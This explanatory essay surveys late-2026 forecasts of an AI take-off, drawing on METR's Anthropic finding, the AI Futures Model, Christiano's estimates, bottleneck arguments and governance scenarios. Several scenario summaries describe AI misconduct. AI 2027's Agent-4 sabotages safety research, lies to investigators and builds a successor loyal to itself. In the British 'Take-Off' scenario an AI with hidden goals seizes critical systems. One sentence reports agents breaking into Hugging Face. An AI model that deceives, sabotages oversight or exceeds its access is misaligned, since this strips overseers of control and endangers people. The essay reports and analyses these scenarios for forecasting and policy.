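METR reports that Anthropic's rate of progress on its internal version of the ECI doubled, but the public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that this doubling is a much bigger deal than it sounds, because the researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

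Cotra first separates growth in effective compute into hardware and software, whose growth rates add up. Suppose that hardware used to contribute growth of h a year and software s. If total growth doubles while hardware growth stays the same, software has to contribute 2s + h, which is 2 + h/s times its old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which implies that hardware had contributed between half as much as software and the same amount. Her estimate assumes that growth in training compute did not speed up and that this split is about right. If hardware had contributed twice as much as software, software growth would have to be 4 times its old rate. Because METR is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times from there on.

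The next step goes from software progress to labour. Because discovery also depends on compute for experiments, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to labour to some power times experiment compute to some power. She gives the two equal weight:

rate of discovery ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so doubling the discovery rate takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. This assumes that labour has an exponent of one half. With an exponent of two thirds, the range would be about 3 to 5 times, and with one third it would be 8 to 27 times. If the exponent is one half but Anthropic's researchers also have twice as much compute for experiments as on the old path, tripling the rate would require 4.5 times the labour instead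 of 9.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more compute for experiments probably does explain some of the acceleration.

In her last step, Cotra accounts for how long the fast progress has lasted. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. In the feedback equation, A has grown more than it otherwise would have, so A^(−β) has shrunk and the same labour produces less progress. Hiring used to make up for this, but companies can't suddenly start hiring several times faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. After several months of that, Cotra guesses that the labour multiple is now about 10. The estimate assumes diminishing returns of ordinary strength, and she describes it as very uncertain.

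Anthropic's staff say that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to the estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and the estimate could easily have been 5 or 20, so many different survey results would have seemed to agree with it.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble of warped time in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would achieve less, because teammates argue, wait for one another and repeat work. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched the uplift by hiring any number of people.

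If the uplift is already that large, and better models raise it further, she thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that the gains will compound. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The three earlier steps are not enough to support this prediction. They infer how much labour must have caused a speed-up that has already happened, but the prediction depends on λ/β, which they leave open. A company could have ten times the labour today and still get a much smaller speed-up from the next tenfold increase.

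### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the whole loop month by month, including the period before AI can do research by itself. In outline, it works like this:

1. Training compute and software efficiency together give effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is.
2. Capability determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is, meaning its judgment about which experiments are worth running.
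3. Coding labour from people and AI, combined with compute, determines how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each.
4. The results improve software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and the company trains a new model that uses the improvements.

The project uses a forecast of compute growth that does not change when AI progress speeds up. Each forecaster enters their own range for every uncertain parameter, and the program draws from those ranges to simulate many possible futures. The model's probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulations that reach it by then. The model treated the last step in the loop as instantaneous until August 2026, when the project began to simulate the time it takes to train each new AI model. This change made very fast take-offs less likely in the simulations.

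One input to the model is an estimate of how capable AI must be to replace all of a company's programmers. The first version measured capability by METR's time horizons, but people disagreed widely about how long a horizon would be enough. The project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder (the project's first milestone) would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That simple calculation put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The full model allows the growth to speed up as AI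 takes over more of the work.

The next stage in the model depends on AI's research taste, measured in standard deviations among human researchers. The forecasters guess that a top researcher's taste makes experiments about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI's taste in the model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A rough calculation shows why this produces such early dates. Suppose that AI has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and that the best human researcher is about three standard deviations better. At 1.7 to 2 times the 2025 pace, AI would close that gap in six or seven months, by March or April 2027.

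Taste is also the parameter with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has a long series of measurements of how well AI chooses experiments. The results of a good choice may take months to appear, and by then the researchers have usually changed several other things.

### The November forecasts, method by method

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

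They responded with several new forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They kept most of these forecasts simple, partly to publish quickly.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
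| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a take-off from software alone is possible | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |

Two rows have two dates each. The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the date is December if the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate, and July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago, because the rise since then would have been steeper.

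The simpler extrapolations, based on research taste, staff reports and Anthropic's automation levels, may be too cautious because they leave out the further acceleration from automation that take-off theorists expect. Even so, they all give a date of mid-2028 or earlier for a SAR. However, the latest date in the table is based on self-reported uplift, so it would be too early if staff exaggerate their uplift.

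The February 2027 figure is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. To get it, the project ran its existing model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations came from the extreme end of the model's range, where AI tended to have better research taste already. When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, it may be bad luck, but the model may also be wrong about how the world works, and filtering its simulations cannot fix that. The group acknowledges this, and it considered several explanations for the failure without reaching a strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May, also moved the date later, because it ruled out simulations in which the acceleration was growing fastest.

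The seven rows mostly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all of them use data from one company and several depend on the same METR estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times. If its estimate is wrong, several of the dates will shift together.

After weighing this evidence, all the forecasters concluded that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that 2028 will be preceded by a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work. Both November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are trying to bring one about, and in the same post they call for companies to pause or pace their work.

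The jump from a SAR to a TED-AI needs a separate argument. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that is superhuman at AI research can soon work out how to make AI that is superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long delay usually think it will come after that research is automated, when AI needs data from medicine, law or management that work inside a data centre cannot supply. METR's findings give them no reason to change that view.

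ronbodkin put this disagreement into the model by dividing research taste into two abilities. The first is telling which small experiments will still work at full scale, which a company can check and therefore train for. The second is telling whether a better score means a better product, which is much harder to check. If both improve at three standard deviations a year, ronbodkin's version gives TED-AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If the second improves at only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029, which is 20 months later but still within the three-year window. Sceptics would need to assume an even slower rate or an additional obstacle to move it outside that window.

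### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano's forecast carries weight partly because of his background and his earlier views. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions, and led AI safety work at OpenAI and then at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In a 2018 essay on take-off speeds, he argued that the transition would be comparatively gradual, with AI already transforming the economy before superintelligence arrived.

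In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano said that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current trajectory, if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is a higher bar than a TED-AI, so his estimate is roughly in line with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, although it looks lower.

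He also put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. That estimate allows for developers taking precautions. If they went ahead at full speed, with no precautions that slowed them significantly, he thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can. The 10% and 50% figures are not directly comparable, because only the second assumes development at full speed.

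A week before the interview appeared, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view because of METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

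He has not published a model behind his one-in-three estimate, so outsiders can't check it the way they can check the AI Futures Project's arithmetic. The estimate is the judgment of a very well-informed person. It is useful because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of parameters, but it does rely on the same METR report as nearly every other forecast made that month.

AI's progress in mathematics is more independent evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have predicted superintelligence was most of a decade away. After seeing AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and considering what it meant for AI research, he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way,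 since researchers can often measure whether a change made training more efficient, but this is less true of the parts that require judgment about what to measure.

Even some sceptics of a take-off now give it a considerable probability. In late November, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at about 20%. Mowshowitz, who is closer to Kokotajlo, would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

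## The case for slower progress or slower effects

People expect a slower three years for several reasons, none of which requires AI to stop improving soon. Some expect the leading companies to run short of money, power, chips or data. Others accept that AI will soon do the work of huge numbers of researchers, but expect most of that labour to end up waiting for computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly. These arguments are independent of each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor's could hold even if there is a take-off.

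### Money, power, chips and data

Progress since 2020 has relied on inputs that grew at rates few industries ever reach. In the table, the power figure comes from Hobbs and colleagues, and the rest come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026.

| Input | Growth per year | Three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training a leading language model | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| Cost of training it | 3.5-fold | 43-fold |
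| Power for training it | 2.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold |

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold. The leading companies have partly avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five.

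After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, and speeding up the industry would be extremely expensive. Companies' capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so quadrupling compute annually means multiplying spending by 2.7. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than 5% of world GDP. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Money was already getting tighter in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

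The physical limits in the OECD paper's annex come from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which estimated how large a single training run each constraint would allow by 2030. Training runs were then growing fourfold a year. If that trend continued, a run in 2030 would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

| Constraint | Largest possible run, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
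| Power | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays as signals pass through the model | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Power is the constraint most likely to bind first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, needed 27 megawatts to train. For a run 5,000 times larger in 2030, Epoch AI assumed chips four times as efficient, a number format that halves the energy per operation, and a training period three times as long, or about seven months. The run would still need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were drawing about 20 gigawatts at the time of the estimate. Without the longer training period, the run would need about 17 gigawatts, and a company in the middle of a take-off would be unlikely to want to wait seven months for each model.

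These limits mostly fall at the end of the window or after it. If training runs grow fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they will reach 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's in early 2028 and 10,000 times in late 2029. So only the most pessimistic estimate for power would stop the trend well before 2030. Electricity is also a political question. Hobbs and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will account for a fifth of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand to 2030, after decades of almost no growth in that demand.

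Construction times could slow progress sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical and the largest sites take longer. If a company waits to see whether one generation of models pays off before it builds for the next, construction time limits how fast it can scale. But builders have beaten some of these estimates. The same article expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, and Epoch AI now expects it to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

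A shortage of data would probably make AI's abilities more uneven across fields without stopping progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and coding, but in biology a model may have to wait for results from real experiments. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth in compute will slow at about the time that natural text runs short.

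The compute that companies used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expected it to catch up with total training compute in 2026 and then grow only fourfold a year. If reasoning training caused the acceleration that began in 2024, progress should have started to slow by now, but METR's November measurements show no sign of this. The slowdown may be late, or something else, such as AI's own contribution to research, may now be sustaining the pace.

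Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that, as a result, Anthropic's subscribers used up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. But those customers also pay for more chips, and each chip is doing more work. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

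Slower growth in compute would delay AI progress less than one might expect. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, companies would have an eighth of the expected amount after three years and be about 15 months behind the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can all continue to the end of the decade, and lists chip shortages, nervous investors and tight regulation among the most likely causes of a slowdown. The delay would be longer if having less compute also slowed the discovery of better methods.

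### More researchers, same computers

A company that automates its research gets far more labour but no extra machines to run experiments on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. With equal weights on labour and compute, the standard formula is:

research output = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

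When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used, labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. The table shows the factor by which output rises if compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

When σ = 0.5, research behaves like a project with six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, so the company completes projects 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time, the experiments still take six months, so the company can at most double its old pace.

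The ceiling depends on the weights as well as the elasticity. If waiting took up only a fifth of the project, the ceiling would be 5 instead of 2. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it might not matter before 2030. But a ceiling of any height rules out research that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calls fairly implausible.

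Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' spending. They collected figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more strongly companies respond to such a change by buying compute instead of hiring, the higher the elasticity. These companies responded strongly, and the estimate was 2.58, which would make compute a weak bottleneck.

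The two economists then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about bigger models. If so, the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to full scale. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they had no good substitute. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, ten times the labour on the same machines produces no extra progress.

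Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake because neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The higher elasticity is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

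Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of take-off, omits the bottleneck.

Much depends on whether researchers can learn what works at full scale from small tests. They already can to some extent, and AI might get better at it. But if full-scale models keep growing, the tests have to shrink relative to them every year, not just once, for the number of useful experiments to keep up with research labour. Some evidence also suggests that small tests miss important things. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

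METR's finding about Anthropic is the best test so far. Cotra calculated that the company's software progress had probably risen to two or three times its old rate. If the formula uses equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could not more than double the old rate. So either experiments matter less than this version of the formula implies, or Anthropic also had more compute for them, as Tadepalli suspects.

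The spending figures give Tadepalli's explanation some support. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute bill was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates nearly $10 billion for the third. This growth is much faster than the company's usual fourfold a year. Some of the money was spent on serving many new customers, and outsiders don't know how much was left for experiments.

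Cunningham and colleagues also tried to judge the whole feedback loop without knowing the elasticity. They estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or compute, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. In September, two months before METR's report, they put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point and thought it was rising.

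### Why better AI may not change much quickly

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organizations can change, so its largest economic effects will take decades. This is what they mean by "normal", and a normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

The essay separates four stages that people tend to conflate: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, some people start using the products, and eventually whole industries reorganize around them. Only the first stage resembles what benchmarks measure. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little at first. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and changed how people worked, which took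 about 40 years.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed about two thirds of cases. Hospitals that have experienced such a failure will want years of evidence before they trust another system, however well it does on a medical exam. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

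Use has grown enormously since then, and the economic figures can still support either side. Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. But this spending went into building data centres, and it would count towards GDP even if nobody used them. Sales are better evidence of use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May.

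Even $45 billion in revenue is only about 0.15% of US GDP. To reach a tenth of GDP, revenue would have to grow nearly 70-fold, which would take until early 2030 if it tripled every year and until early 2028 if it continued to grow tenfold a year, as it did in 2025. Revenue is a crude measure, because customers may gain more or less than they pay, but the gap between these dates shows how much the argument depends on whether the current boom lasts. In either case, I do not expect GDP data to settle the question before 2029.

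 The exception would be another two years of tenfold growth, which would be hard to miss in any statistic.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project responded to the essay by arguing that AI was already spreading unusually fast, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. It also argued, more importantly for a take-off, that AI research doesn't need hospitals or factories to adopt anything. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and takes place inside the companies that understand AI best. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved.

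In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that could do the full range of human work, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were deployed in the near future. They expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon and to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive.

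AI's effects may be slow even if its capabilities take off. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve, AI that designs it in an afternoon would bring it to patients only two years sooner. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously. But they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators have to give permission.

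Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for this to happen. They distinguish between the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms and the broad ones that produce most economic value. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI training efficient while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check or has little training data. They add that the two kinds of ability would not separate completely, since AI would also improve at coding and mathematics.

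Slow adoption offers less protection against harm than it might seem to. As Chan and colleagues observe, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need any business to adopt them either. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about GDP can still worry about what happens inside an AI company.

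Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the take-off, for different reasons. They think AI has become more general in a series of steps, from hand-written programs to models that follow plain instructions, and that nobody knows how many steps remain or whether current methods can reach the next one. Much of the knowledge needed for real work comes from doing it, as developers of self-driving cars found, so AI can't acquire it all inside a data centre. They also think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in many tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because the obstacle in both cases is the world's unpredictability rather than a lack of intelligence.

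The mathematics results of autumn 2026 seem to fit that view badly, since they went well past what human mathematicians had managed. But computers can check proofs in a way that they can't check political judgment. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a take-off better than the mathematics results do. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, and it resembles proving a theorem much less than making a training run more efficient does.

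## The case that governance decides the outcome

A shortage of chips or slow adoption by customers would hold AI back unintentionally, but people could also hold it back on purpose. By mid-2026, many of the people building AI wanted that option. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of the leading companies signed a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, accepts that progress may one day be so fast that the world has to pace it. The signatories turned to a government because a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, a problem that the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum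 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma.

Governance can change when a capability arrives, how safe it is, how widely it is shared, and who controls it. Any of these can change without the others. If a company pauses for six months and its researchers do no work in that time, every capability arrives six months later and nothing else improves. If a government seizes the company and keeps the same staff working at the same pace, the dates don't change but the government takes control. Scenario writers tend to combine these effects, describing one well-governed world where everything goes right and one badly governed world where everything goes wrong.

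### The vote in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to show how two different decisions could play out in the same world. Its two endings are identical until October 2027. By then a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Its performance on some safety research improves when they add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting sabotage. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

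The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers want it to stop. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing their votes would be enough to change the ending.

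In *AI 2027*, the company makes a few quick fixes after the vote to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee and then the government, mostly by being extremely useful. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

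In the slowdown ending, after the vote, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to communicate in messages that people can read. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. The switch slows research, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to close the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

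In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, just four months later than in the race ending. The vote barely changes the date, but it decides whether humanity survives. But by 2029, ten to twenty executives and officials direct the most powerful technology in history, and no ordinary billionaire can compete with them.

By 2029, formal governance is much the same in both endings. Both have the Oversight Committee and a treaty between the US and China, which the two countries' AIs negotiate and a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 enforces. In the race ending, neither country's AI cares about people. In the slowdown ending, the American AI does what its makers want and gets them a good deal. Humanity survives in that ending because the committee votes to act on a warning and researchers then find a working method of alignment within about three months. If alignment had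 taken them ten years, the same vote might have achieved very little.

The slowdown also relies on OpenBrain having a lead it can give up. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published in January, describes a variant in which two American rivals are only one month behind. A committee in that position could not stop its best model for long without losing first place to a company it doesn't oversee.

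### Five scenarios for British officials

The Government Office for Science compares scenarios that differ in much more than one vote. Its team began with six important and very uncertain factors: how capable AI becomes, how widely its development and use are distributed, whether it stays secure and under control, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well nations cooperate.

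The method dates from 2023, when the list had five items. The team defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that seemed incoherent, a technique called morphological analysis. This left 13, and experts voted for the five that they considered most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, rewrote all the evidence and stories, and added "Augmented Growth", partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

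| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the remaining scenario, "Open Frontier", progress slows, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best private ones. This spreads both the economic benefits and the ability to launch cyberattacks.

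The sharpest contrast is between "Take-Off" and "Augmented Growth". In "Take-Off", automated research sets off rapid improvement in AI. The US and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War, so officials dismiss safety concerns. The leading AI picked up hidden goals during training, and by 2030 it controls critical systems. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous accidents have led governments to cooperate. The EU, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and other allies share safety standards, and AI generally does what its developers intend. But compliance is partial, and countries increasingly suspect one another of cheating.

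Shared standards alone don't explain why "Augmented Growth" scores four points higher on security than "Take-Off", because AI is also much less capable in "Augmented Growth". "Transformation Economy" gives a better comparison because it has the same capability score as "Augmented Growth" and the lowest score for cooperation. Its security score is 4, which is three points higher than in "Take-Off", with less capable AI but no more cooperation. The two worlds with equal capability differ most in who benefits, because two American companies dominate "Transformation Economy".

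The US government is deeply involved in the "Take-Off" scenario. America's leading companies have joined a public-private partnership, and the government gets new systems first. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. But there is no agreement between states, and no official is willing to act on bad news.

The office left only British policy out of the scenarios, so they include American and Chinese decisions. That suits a country that can't set the pace of AI by itself. A department might propose that British experts test every leading model before release. In "Augmented Growth" this could work, because allies already share standards. In "Take-Off" the dangerous use begins inside the American partnership months before Britain sees anything, so the tests would come too late. The department would learn that its policy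 depends on early access, which it could try to negotiate now.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. They differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is concentrated or dispersed. Each has a year-by-year storyline and several possible endings, so later decisions can still change the result.

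Treating concentration as a separate question is useful because it changes what a regulator has to do. If two companies lead instead of twenty, a government has fewer sets of data centres to inspect and needs fewer companies to agree to a slowdown. But it also has to worry about what those two will do with their power, since either could seize control more easily. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged informal feedback with existing projects, including *AI 2027*, so its work isn't independent support for the other scenarios.

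### Plan A

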